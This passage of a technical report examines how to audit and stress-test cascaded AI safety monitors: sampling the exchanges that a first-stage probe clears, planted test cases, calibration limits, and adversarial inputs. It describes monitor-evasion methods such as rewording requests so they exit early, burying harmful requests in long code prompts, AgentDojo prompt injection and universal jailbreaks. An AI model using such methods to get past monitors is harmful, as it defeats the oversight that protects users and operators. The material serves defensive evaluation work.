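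An audit can be far more likely to find exit misses if it uses the first stage's scores to choose which exits to review. Suppose that eight of the ten exit misses are among the 18,900 highest-scoring exits, the top 2%. Auditing a random tenth of that group takes 1,890 reviews and has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9^8) of finding at least one exit miss. The same number of reviews spread evenly over all exits would have a 2% chance.

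Each hit in the high-scoring group now counts as ten exit misses instead of 1,000, so the estimate is much steadier. Over 30 days, the operator would expect about 24 hits, which gives an estimate of 240 exit misses in the group. That is eight a day, with a 95% range of roughly five to 11 a day.

Pinterest runs an audit of this kind every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by (s^γ + ε), where s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, γ sets how strongly the audit favours high scores, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. A language model labels the selected items. With γ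 at 1, the share of violations in the sample was six to 11 times as high as when selection depended on views alone.

Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. With γ that high, the audit almost never selects a low-scoring violation, but any it does select gets a very large weight in the estimate.

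A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the score in their simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while the intervals widened by 27% and then 63%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes the same point about stratified sampling, in which a classifier sorts items into groups and reviewers label a random sample from each. A bad classifier makes the groups less useful, but the human labels still determine the result. The operator can therefore use the first stage's score to guide the audit's sampling, even though the audit is meant to find that stage's mistakes.

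Combining the two approaches gives some protection against a misleading score. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a method that divides items into groups and then favours suspicious items within each group. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, uniform sampling had 1.65 times the mean squared error of the combined method, while favouring suspicious items without groups did slightly worse than uniform sampling. On images of handwritten digits with 100 labels, uniform sampling had about nine times the error of the combined method. On another set of digits, the version without groups did better than the combined method. The rarest errors in these tests affected 0.44% of items, more than 400 times the rate of exit misses in the invented traffic, so the size of the gains may not carry over.

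### Why some of the audit must stay uniform

Two of the ten exit misses in the example are outside the high-scoring group. An audit confined to that group would never find them, and weighting could not correct for the omission because their chance of selection is zero. They may also be the most important misses, because someone who has learned to evade the first stage will produce exchanges with very low scores.

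Dobi and colleagues' constant ε prevents a chance of exactly zero, but in their simulation it is only one millionth. A monitor that people are trying to evade needs more than that. The operator can reserve a fixed number of reviews for the low-scoring exits and select them uniformly:

| Clean exits | Number a day | Exit misses | Audited a day | Weight of a hit | Chance of any hit in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
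| Highest-scoring 2% | 18,900 | 8 | 1,890 | 10 | 57% |
| All others | 926,100 | 2 | 945 | 980 | 0.2% |

On average, the 945 uniform reviews a day will find an exit miss only about once every 16 months. They are meant to limit how much harm could go undetected among the low scores. If attackers found a way to get 200 harmful exchanges a day through with very low scores, the uniform reviews would find about six of them in a month, while the reviews of high-scoring exits would find none.

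When an audit finds no harm, the rule of three gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This limit is the probability p at which n cases without an event would be only 5% likely, and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

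In the invented traffic, one clean exit in 94,500 is harmful. To show that the rate is no higher than that, a uniform audit would need 3 × 94,500 = 283,500 reviews without finding a harmful exit. At 945 reviews a day, this would take 300 days, during which the traffic, the monitor and the attackers would all change. The audit would probably fail anyway, because if the true rate were 1 in 94,500, the sample would contain three harmful exits on average and the chance of it containing none would be 5%. An operator can realistically demonstrate only a limit well above the true rate.

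The month's audit therefore supports a range of recall figures. Over 30 days, the second stage catches 2,430 of the 2,700 harmful exchanges escalated to it, and the high-scoring exits contribute an estimated 240 exit misses. If the low-scoring exits contain no harm, recall is 2,430/2,940, or 83%. But 28,350 uniform reviews without a hit can rule out only rates above 1 in 9,450. At that rate, there would be another 2,940 exit misses in the month and recall would be 41%, so an operator who reports 83% should also report the lower figure.

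These figures also assume that someone has found all the harmful exchanges among the escalated ones, including the nine a day that the second stage clears. Finding those nine requires a separate audit of the exchanges the second stage clears, which is easier than auditing the clean exits because harm is about 15 times as common.

The whole procedure is short:

1. Before looking at any results, divide the clean exits into groups by score and set a chance of selection for each group, with none at zero.
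2. When an exchange exits, select it or not by drawing a random number. Record its score, its chance of selection and the versions of both stages.
3. Run the second stage on the selected exchanges, and have a person check everything it flags as well as a random share of what it clears.
4. Add up the weights of the confirmed hits, and report each group separately with its confidence interval, or with the rule of three where there were no hits.

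### Planted test cases

An operator can get harmful examples much faster by writing them. If the operator plants 1,000 harmful exchanges in the monitor's input and the first stage escalates 900, its recall on those exchanges is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 88% to 92%. The hypothetical traffic would take ten days to produce 1,000 harmful exchanges, and the operator would not know which ones they were.

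GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both test their offline monitors with transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript, but Anthropic does not publish how many reach a human reviewer. GovAI recommends that companies publish that figure, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. Tests of a cascade should likewise start each planted case at the first stage and follow it through every later step, because a test that starts at the second stage cannot reveal an exit miss.

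Planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. The probe that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini caught 74% of attacks spread over several turns and 58% of attacks rewritten as stories. Its recall on a planted test of these attacks could have been anywhere from 58% to 74%, depending on the mix. An average over planted cases estimates recall on real traffic only if their mix matches the mix of real attacks, which the operator does not know.

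Misconduct that people happen to notice is a poor measure of what early exits miss. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases.

With planted cases, an operator can detect within a day that an update has made the first stage worse at recognising a known attack. Finding harm that nobody anticipated requires an audit, and the operator can then turn any examples it uncovers into new planted cases.

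### Errors in the second verdict

The arithmetic so far assumes that the audit labels every selected exchange correctly. In practice, the second stage will do most of the labelling, and its mistakes affect the estimate.

False alarms do the most damage. Dobi and colleagues give the relation

measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ),

where θ is the true rate of harm, r is the labeller's recall and f is its false positive rate. Suppose the second stage has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 1,000. Among the clean exits, θ is 1 in 94,500, so more than 99% of the audit's hits would be false. A uniform audit of 945 exits would produce about one false hit a day, and each would count as 1,000 exit misses.

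If r and f are known, the relation can be solved for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Pinterest applies when labelling errors become large enough to matter. It is of little use for exit misses because an error of 0.001 percentage points in f would roughly double the estimate or reduce it to zero, and nobody can measure f that precisely. Having a person check every hit is simpler, and it is practical at a few hits a day.

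Human reviewers who check only the second stage's hits will not find the harmful exchanges it clears during the audit. If the second stage has 90% recall on exit misses, the audit will undercount them by about 10%. But its recall may be much lower here than on escalated traffic, because it may well misclassify the same exchanges as the first stage. Mixing planted cases into the audit sample gives a rough measure of this recall. No estimate will include harm that both the second stage and the human reviewers fail to detect.

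A further error comes from using different standards to label different exchanges. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were to have an X-ray, and those who passed were to get a telephone call about a week later. The researchers combined both sets of results as if they were equivalent, but 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the figures, the share of passing patients who had no fracture fell below the 97% that the test was supposed to achieve. An operator makes the same mistake if experts label the escalated exchanges but the second stage alone labels the audited exits. De Groot and colleagues advise reporting results separately for each standard.

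The software that calculates the figures also needs checking. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) evaluated a two-tier safety review and then audited its own analysis. The audit found a bug that had inflated the language-model reviewer's agreement with the dataset's labels from 75.0% to 91.1%.

### Good offline scores, poor alarms

Developers usually choose a probe by its AUROC on a test set. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examined how well AUROC predicts performance once the probe has a fixed threshold and a limit on false alarms. Gao set each monitor's threshold on separate calibration data to keep false alarms within 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and then ran the test once.

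Two of the monitors combined a probe with information from the visible text. One identified high-stakes inputs, the task that McKenzie and colleagues studied, and had an AUROC of 0.957. The other predicted whether a model would refuse a request and had an AUROC of 0.935. With the 5% limit, which is close to the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates, the first monitor detected only 64% of the positive cases and the second only 72%. As the first stage of a cascade with these thresholds, they would have cleared the other 36% and 28%.

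The result was much worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to hijack an AI agent. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction. One version had an AUROC of 0.92 when scored attempt by attempt, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. Two other versions had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data, at a threshold meant to limit the rate to 10%. The calibration data evidently did not resemble the test data closely enough, and any calibrated threshold for clean exits has the same weakness.

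AUROC can fall even when detection at a given false alarm limit improves. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to concentrate on low false alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao treats this result as exploratory because the test results were already known and a similar attempt at the 5% limit failed. The AgentDojo test also had two fewer positive cases than the minimum fixed in advance. Probes improved detection considerably on the first two tasks, so Gao does not conclude that they are useless, but a high AUROC is not enough to justify a threshold.

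Gao also shows that an error rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is specified. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of an agent's steps will do so at least once in 40% of ten-step tasks, if the steps are independent. Exit misses accumulate in the same way. In the invented traffic, a harmful exchange has a 10% chance of a clean exit. Someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one clean exit, but almost no chance of avoiding escalation every time. The chance of at least one clean exit matters if one answer is enough to do harm, while the chance of avoiding escalation every time matters if the operator can ban the user after a single detection. An audit should therefore record which user and which task each exchange belongs to.

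Detection was poor partly because there was too little calibration data. To certify a 5% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence, Gao needed at least 59 independent harmless cases, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The high-stakes task had only 69, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them, and the monitor raised false alarms on 0.7% of harmless inputs when the limit allowed 5%. A fourth task had 23 cases, too few to certify any threshold.

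For clean exits, the same calculation applies to harmful cases. A designer needs at least 59 independent harmful examples to certify that no more than 5% of harmful items score low enough to exit, and at least 299 to certify a limit of 1%. Rewordings of one jailbreak would not count as independent examples. With only the minimum number of examples, the exit threshold can be no higher than the lowest score among them, so a single harmful example that the first stage scores low may force the cascade to escalate most of its traffic.

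## Testing against inputs shaped to be cleared early

People who want to misuse a model can keep changing a request until it gets through, whereas planted test cases do not adapt to the monitor. A cascade is an easy target because these people only need a low score from its weakest classifier.

### What attackers gain from an early exit

Take a cascade with clean exits only. Let e be the share of harmful items that exit after the first stage, and m the share of escalated harmful items that the second stage misses. Then

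missed share = e + (1 − e) × m

recall = (1 − e) × (1 − m).

In the invented day of traffic, e and m are both 10%, so recall is 81%. If attackers learn to lower their first-stage scores and push e up to 50%, recall falls to the 45% calculated earlier for a deteriorating first stage. Even a perfect second stage would raise it only to 50%.

Improving the second stage also raises recall less as more harmful inputs exit early. Each percentage point taken off m adds 0.9 points to recall when e is 10%, but only 0.5 points when e is 50%.

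The calculation assumes that m stays at 10% during the attack, but it may rise or fall. A change that fools one classifier often fools another, which would raise m. Alternatively, the skilled attackers' inputs may all exit early and leave only clumsy attempts for the second stage, which would lower m. A test therefore has to measure e and m separately.

### Comparing a cascade with its own last stage

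Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, give a general version of this relation for any number of stages. They compare a cascade with a system that runs the last stage on everything. Items that reach the last stage get the same verdict in both systems, so any difference comes from items that stop earlier:

cascade's error − last stage's error = Σ P(Sᵢ) × [P(stage i is wrong | Sᵢ) − P(last stage would be wrong | Sᵢ)],

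where Sᵢ means that analysis stops at stage i, and the sum runs over every stage before the last. Attackers can therefore widen the difference in two ways. They can make more items stop early, or they can make the early verdicts worse compared with what the last stage would have said.

A hypothetical test shows both effects. Testers send 1,000 harmful requests through a cascade, first in their original wording and then reworded to exit early. They also run the second stage on the requests that exit early.

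| | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Exited, second stage would have caught it | 60 | 400 |
| Exited, second stage would have missed it | 40 | 100 |
| Escalated and caught | 810 | 450 |
| Escalated and missed | 90 | 50 |
| Recall of the cascade | 81% | 45% |
| Recall of the second stage on everything | 87% | 85% |

Rewording barely affects the second stage, but the cascade's shortfall against it grows from 6 points to 40. If only the share of inputs exiting early had changed, the shortfall would have been 30 points (50% × 60%). The other 10 points arise because the second stage would have caught 80% of the early exits after rewording, compared with 60% before.

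Alarm exits, where the monitor stops early with a verdict of "harmful", give attackers another way to corrupt early verdicts. A harmful item that used to stop early as "harmful" may now stop early as "harmless". The escalation rate stays the same, so the operator can't detect the change by watching it.

Sun and colleagues conclude that, even without an attack, a cascade makes more errors than its last stage alone if the last stage is at least as accurate as the earlier stages on every group of items that stops early, and more accurate on at least one. They call this condition mild.

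In a cascade with only clean exits, the first part of the condition is true by definition for harmful items. The first stage is wrong about every harmful item that exits, so the second stage can't do worse. On harmless items that exit, the second stage can't do better, because the first stage is right about all of them, and it might have flagged some. If the second stage's threshold is fixed and its verdict is final, adding a first stage can therefore reduce recall and false alarms but can't increase either.

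A designer can use the reduction in false alarms to make the second stage stricter. Suppose an operator is willing to refuse 0.05% of harmless traffic. A classifier that runs on everything must keep its false positive rate at 0.05%, but one that runs only on the 5.5% of traffic that a first stage escalates can wrongly flag about 0.9% of what it receives. Suppose also that the classifier catches 80% of harmful exchanges at the tighter limit and 95% of the escalated ones at the looser limit (both figures are invented). If the first stage clears 10% of harmful exchanges (e = 10%), the cascade's recall is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, compared with 80% for the classifier alone. The advantage disappears when e reaches 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 16%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the harmless exchanges that are escalated tend to look suspicious and are harder to clear.

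Evidence is mixed on whether real cascades satisfy the condition. Before any attack, 16 of the 23 two-stage cascades in Sun and colleagues' study were less accurate than their last stage, three were equally accurate and four were more accurate. The four more accurate cascades all used Phi-3-medium, the least accurate last stage in the study. Each test set had 200 items, so a difference of two percentage points is four items.

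A monitor that uses more compute doesn't always catch more attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which uses more compute, missed 8.7%. On attacks rewritten as stories, Flash missed about half as many as the probe. Neither classifier is better on everything, which may be why the error of their cascade seemed to rise when it sent too many inputs to Flash.

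Cunningham and colleagues compared a cascade with its second stage, a small text classifier, running alone. Both refused 0.1% of chats in a public collection. On escalated exchanges, the cascade averaged the classifier's score with a probe's. It let fewer attacks through than the classifier alone and used about one hundredth of the compute.

These counterexamples come from fixed collections of attacks that nobody had adjusted to lower the probe's score. They are good evidence that a cascade can beat its last stage on such attacks. Sun and colleagues measured what happens when attackers adapt.

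### Attacks on cascades that answer questions

Sun and colleagues tested 33 cascades with two or three stages on nine datasets, with tasks such as classifying news, answering questions and solving arithmetic problems. In each cascade, a small language model answers first. Another small model, which they call the decision module, judges whether that answer is good enough, and if it isn't, a larger model answers instead.

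In some tests, the attackers knew every component of the cascade and altered the inputs to exploit it. In others, they prepared the alterations on one cascade and used them unchanged on cascades made of different models. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for four two-stage cascades before and after an attack prepared on the cascade in the top row. The shortfall is the last stage's accuracy minus the cascade's.

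| Models | Cascade | Last stage alone | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, then Phi-3-medium | 78 → 21 | 76 → 63 | −2 → 42 |
| BLOOM-0.56B, then Qwen3-32B | 82 → 37 | 84 → 69 | 2 → 32 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, then DeepSeek-R1-70B | 84.5 → 45.5 | 85 → 51 | 0.5 → 5.5 |
| Grok-3-mini, then Claude Opus 4.5 | 94 → 74.5 | 94 → 88 | 0 → 13.5 |

The attack transferred well, even to a cascade of commercial models that the attackers could not inspect. But not all of the lost accuracy was due to the cascade design. With DeepSeek-R1-70B as the last stage, the cascade lost 39 points, while the last stage by itself lost 34.

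In the top row, the decision module was right about when to stop on 86.5% of items before the attack and on 18% afterwards, which is worse than chance. GPT-2 answered 84% of the altered items wrongly, and the decision module can have correctly escalated at most 18% of all items, so at least 66% must have left early with a wrong answer, compared with at most 13.5% before the attack. Average compute per item fell by only 10%, so an operator who monitored only compute would have seen little sign of the attack. In another cascade it fell by 55%, which would have been easier to notice.

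Attacking the decision module alone generally reduced accuracy more than attacking the small answering model alone, and attacking both did the most damage. In a typical monitor, the first stage's score determines both the verdict and whether to stop, so attackers only need to lower one number. A cascade that escalates on a separate signal, like the delegation-value probe described earlier, at least requires attackers to manipulate two values.

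One of the nine datasets consists of harmful requests. On these, a cascade can fail because a weak model answers a request that the stronger one would have refused. Sun and colleagues report that their attack raised jailbreak success rates by up to 81.4%.

The defences tested against the attack on the cascade restored only part of the lost accuracy. On a set of news headlines, the attack reduced accuracy from 78% to 23%. Adding random noise to the altered part of the input raised it to 29%, and filters that remove unusual-looking text raised it to between 41.5% and 50%.

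Stricter filters stopped more attacks but also interfered with more ordinary inputs. At its strictest, a filter for improbable text stopped 62.5% of attacks and affected 25% of ordinary inputs. A filter for odd characters affected 6.5% of ordinary inputs but stopped only about a quarter of attacks. A monitor could use such a filter to escalate suspicious inputs without altering them, but even the filter for odd characters might roughly double a 5.5% escalation rate. Filters for strange text also can't detect an attack written as a normal story.

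Real monitors may do better than these cascades. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and got only 48% of the items right before the attack, so it was an unusually weak first stage. The attackers also succeeded whenever the final answer was wrong, whereas someone who evades a monitor still needs a useful answer from the monitored model, which can be difficult to get. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. On difficult science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and the other cut it to 49%. The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the attack, so attackers may well find ones that reduce it less.

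### Why certified stages do not make a certified cascade

A classifier is locally robust at an input if no change to that input up to some size ε alters its verdict. A certifier is a procedure that tries to prove this for one input at a time, and such proofs are possible for some classifiers.

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied cascades of image classifiers that use certification as the stopping rule. Such a cascade returns the verdict of the first model that can certify its own verdict, and earlier work had treated the cascade's verdict as certified too.

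They prove with a simple counterexample that this is a mistake. Suppose model A runs first and cannot certify its verdict on a picture x, so model B runs and certifies "cat", which becomes the cascade's answer. Now suppose A can certify "dog" on a picture x′ that differs from x by less than ε. The cascade stops at A and answers "dog". B would still answer "cat" for x′, but the cascade no longer runs B. Both certificates are valid, but neither covers a change in which model decides.

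The problem also occurs in trained models. One cascade for handwritten digits was accurate and supposedly certified on 96% of test images. Mangal and colleagues found small changes that altered the verdict on 89% of those images, reducing the cascade's accuracy to 11%. The best single model in the cascade had a valid guarantee for 95.5% of the test images.

The effect was much smaller on a set of colour photographs. In one setting with these photographs, the attack reduced the cascade's accuracy from 57% to 50%, still above the 46% guaranteed for the best single model. The attack pushed the cascade below the best single model's guarantee in seven of the 15 settings tested, and all seven used handwritten digits.

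An operator who certifies the stages of a monitor separately could overlook harmful requests that the first stage clears. Proving that the second stage flags a harmful request and every small variation on it doesn't protect against variations that never reach that stage. The operator also needs to prove that the first stage escalates the request and all of those variations. If both proofs hold for the same request and the second stage's verdict is final, no small change can get the request cleared.

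Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting as an alternative, in which the result counts as certified only if the uncertified votes could not change the winner. This is sound, but it requires running every model on every input, so it gives up the compute savings of a cascade. Certificates also have a more basic limitation for text monitors. In these experiments, ε limits how much each picture's pixel values can change, but there is no comparable limit on how far someone can reword a request.

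### Harmful requests in long prompts

Attackers don't always need a sophisticated method. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful cybersecurity requests before, among or after large amounts of ordinary code. A similar set of harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table shows how some of their classifiers performed.

| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
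|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The linear probe fails because the code dilutes the request's effect on the average score. If each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 8 and every other token scores −1, the average is 3.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens and −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000. A prompt with no harmful request would average −1, which is almost the same.

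The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had the same problem to a lesser degree. The selected probe avoids most of it by using the highest weighted average from any window of ten tokens. Relying on single tokens removes the dilution completely, but a long prompt has so many tokens that some will score high by chance, which explains the 44% false-alarm rate. Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on long prompts. It missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much.

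As a first stage, each probe would have a lower threshold than in these tests and would miss fewer attacks. That helps little when a harmful prompt and an ordinary one have nearly the same score, because a threshold low enough to escalate the harmful prompt will usually escalate the ordinary one too. If the linear probe still cleared 99.1% of the long attacks, a cascade with Flash as its second stage would catch fewer than 1% of them, even though Flash alone catches 94%. A test with short prompts would not show this problem, because the linear probe misses only 14% of short attacks.

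A probe that performs well on long prompts may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the classifier.

### Anthropic's red-team results

The best evidence in favour of cascades under deliberate attack comes from Anthropic's bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight questions about weapons and paid them to find a single method that gets the defended model to answer all eight. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an undefended model gives.

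The programme tested four systems in turn. The 95% Poisson intervals below treat vulnerabilities as independent rare events and give the range of underlying rates compatible with each count.

| System | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
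| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Production cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The two-stage cascade had the same observed rate of vulnerabilities as the single classifier. This is encouraging, but seven vulnerabilities in total are too few to show that the two systems are equally robust. The data are compatible with a true rate for the cascade of anywhere from about a sixth to ten times the single classifier's.

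The production cascade had the lowest observed rate, but its interval includes the observed rates of all the other systems. If the true rates were 5.1 and 8.8 per million, red-teamers would need to send more than seven million queries to each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The intervals understate the uncertainty because the queries are not independent attempts. A red-teamer may use thousands of queries to refine one idea. The monitors also guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 for the single classifier and the two-stage cascade, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production cascade. The second stage of both cascades came from a newer model than the single classifier did, so it may have compensated for harm that the first stage let through.

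Before testing the cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the programme's eight questions and gave participants the old four with their marking schemes. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. Some of these changes probably made the red-teaming more effective, in which case the comparison understates the cascades' robustness.

The counts leave out some successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) later reported a fully automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, the family that all these systems belong to. A low discovery rate among human red-teamers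 therefore does not limit what an automated attacker can achieve.

These results also do not show whether the successful attacks exited after the first stage or got past both, because they measure only the whole system. A designer would need to know which happened to fix the five vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade, since early exits would call for a better first stage and attacks that got past both would call for a better second stage.

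### Requiring several classifiers to agree

An early exit is harder to exploit if it requires more than one "harmless" verdict. Suppose a monitor has two first-stage classifiers and lets an exchange exit only if both clear it. If each clears 10% of harmful exchanges and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful exchanges exit early. Recall in the running example rises from 81% to 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%.

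If both classifiers must agree to clear an input, an attack that raises one classifier's clearance rate to 50% and leaves the other's at 10% raises e to only 5%, for a recall of 85.5%. If the attack raises both rates to 50%, e is between 25% (independent mistakes) and 50% (identical mistakes). Requiring agreement therefore helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. It also raises the escalation rate, since either classifier can cause an escalation. If each escalates 5.5% of harmless traffic, together they escalate between 5.5% and 11%.

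Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, tested an agreement rule inside a single language model. They attached a classifier to each of the model's 12 layers and let the model stop once a layer's verdict had held for the next six layers. They then attacked this model by substituting words in the input, and compared it with the full model and with one that stops as soon as a single classifier is confident. The table shows accuracy on three tasks, two of which ask whether one sentence follows from another.

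| Stopping rule | Sentence pairs, before → after | Varied sentence pairs, before → after | Reviews, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 89.6% → 5.5% | 84.1% → 9.8% | 97.2% → 7.3% |
| One confident classifier | 89.4% → 9.2% | 82.2% → 15.4% | 97.2% → 11.4% |
| Agreement | 89.9% → 19.3% | 85.0% → 30.2% | 97.4% → 18.1% |

Early exits made this model more robust, another case in which the last stage was not the best. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call overthinking, in which later layers pick up irrelevant details and overturn a correct early verdict. Exiting on agreement helped more than exiting on confidence because an attack had to fool several classifiers in a row. But the attack still succeeded on most inputs, and the classifiers shared a single model, which limits how different their mistakes could be. The agreement rule also saved less time, making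 the model 1.57 times as fast as the full one in the main tests, compared with 1.95 times for the confidence rule.

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) describes a system that recognises road signs with 20 separate models, made by randomly perturbing a base model and retraining each copy. The system runs three models first and stops if enough agree. Otherwise, it adds models one at a time. If too few models still agree after all 20 have run, it treats the picture as an attack and can ask a person to classify it.

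The system ran an average of 8.4 models per picture when it required unanimity and 3.1 when it required only a majority. With false alarms at 4%, stopping early lowered the rate of successful defence by just 2.2% compared with running all 20 models.

This test favours the defence, because Song and colleagues built the attacks against the base model only. They found that such attacks also fooled a newly trained model 7% to 17% of the time. An attacker who could study or query the new models might succeed much more often. The system counters this by making different models on every device and replacing them over time, which would be hard for a company that serves one monitored model to everyone.

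Pairing a probe with a small text classifier is more promising for a monitor than pairing two similar text classifiers, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores agree less. However, the text classifier would have to run on all traffic. In Anthropic's earlier two-stage cascade, the small language model that ran on all traffic used about 77% of the system's compute. A second probe would add almost no compute, but it would read the same activations as the first, so an attack on one might well work on the other.

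### A test protocol

A useful test has to show how often attacks succeed and which stage they got past. It also needs rules that everyone agrees on beforehand. Earlier studies had used inconsistent definitions and settings, so *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo, 2026) compared 19 attacks and 15 defences under one definition of success and fixed query budgets. No defence was best against every attack, which is a good reason to report results for each kind of attack. The following protocol applies these ideas to a cascade with clean exits.

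1. **Settle the rules.** Before the test, fix the thresholds and versions of both stages, the number of attempts each attacker may make, and what counts as success. An attempt should succeed only if the cascade lets it through and the model's answer is detailed enough to be harmful.
2. **Pair each attack with its original.** Start with harmful requests in plain wording, and group the altered versions by what they change, such as length, number of turns, style or the form of the answer. Include versions with random alterations as a control. Sun and colleagues found that even these noticeably reduced accuracy.
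3. **Separate the attackers.** Keep everything written by some attackers out of the training data. Cunningham and colleagues did this for their collection of about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, so their classifiers could not benefit from having seen the same person's other work.
4. **Vary what attackers know.** Let one group see only what an ordinary user would see, and give another group the first stage's scores. The difference between their results shows how much the monitor depends on secrecy. Check also whether a pause in the response reveals that the first stage has escalated it.
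5. **Run the second stage on everything.** Record both scores for each item, along with the decision the cascade would have made. This produces the four counts in the invented test above, from which the operator can calculate e, m and the recall of each system.
6. **Report each kind of attack separately.** Give the worst result as well as the average, with confidence intervals that treat variations on one attack as a single example. When comparing the cascade with its second stage alone, set both to the same false positive rate on ordinary traffic.
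7. **Repeat the successful attacks on the deployed system.** Cunningham and colleagues discovered that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks, and a test of the classifiers alone would not find these.
8. **Repeat the test after any change to either stage.** A new first stage changes which items reach the second, so earlier measurements of m may no longer apply.

Inputs that raise costs by forcing escalation need their own tests, and none of this replaces the audit of clean exits.

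The operator can use the four counts to decide what to fix. If most successful attacks exited and the second stage would have caught them, the operator should lower the exit threshold, improve the first stage or require a second classifier to agree. If most reached the second stage and passed, the operator should improve that stage. Both stages need improvement for attacks that exited but would also have passed the second stage, because escalating them would use more compute without catching them.

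## Testing against inputs shaped to be escalated or falsely flagged

Attackers can also push first-stage scores up. Harmless requests made to look suspicious trigger unnecessary second-stage runs, which attackers may use to raise the operator's costs or to fill the second stage so that a harmful request goes unchecked. They may also plant suspicious-looking text in someone else's legitimate work so that the monitor blocks it. An evasion test does not measure these attacks because it counts only the harmful requests that get through.

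### Slowdown attacks

The idea comes from image recognition. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) presents DeepSloth, an attack on early-exit networks, which stop as soon as one of their internal classifiers is confident. DeepSloth changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice but enough to keep the early classifiers uncertain, so the network runs to the end.

Efficacy is a score for how well a network uses its exits. It is close to 1 if nearly all pictures leave very early and 0 if none do. The DeepSloth attack reduced efficacy by 90 to 100%. In one network, efficacy fell from 0.77 to 0.01 and accuracy fell from 88% to 13%.

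Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers did not have this effect. They often made the early classifiers confidently wrong, and under one of them the same network's efficacy rose to 0.85. *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* (Haque and Yang, 2023) likewise found that such attacks mostly did not increase computation by much. On two of the networks it tested, 25% to 37% of the images altered by one method went more than one exit further. That matters little in a network with many exits, but in a two-stage cascade going even one exit further means running the full second stage. An operator therefore needs to test for slowdown separately from wrong answers.

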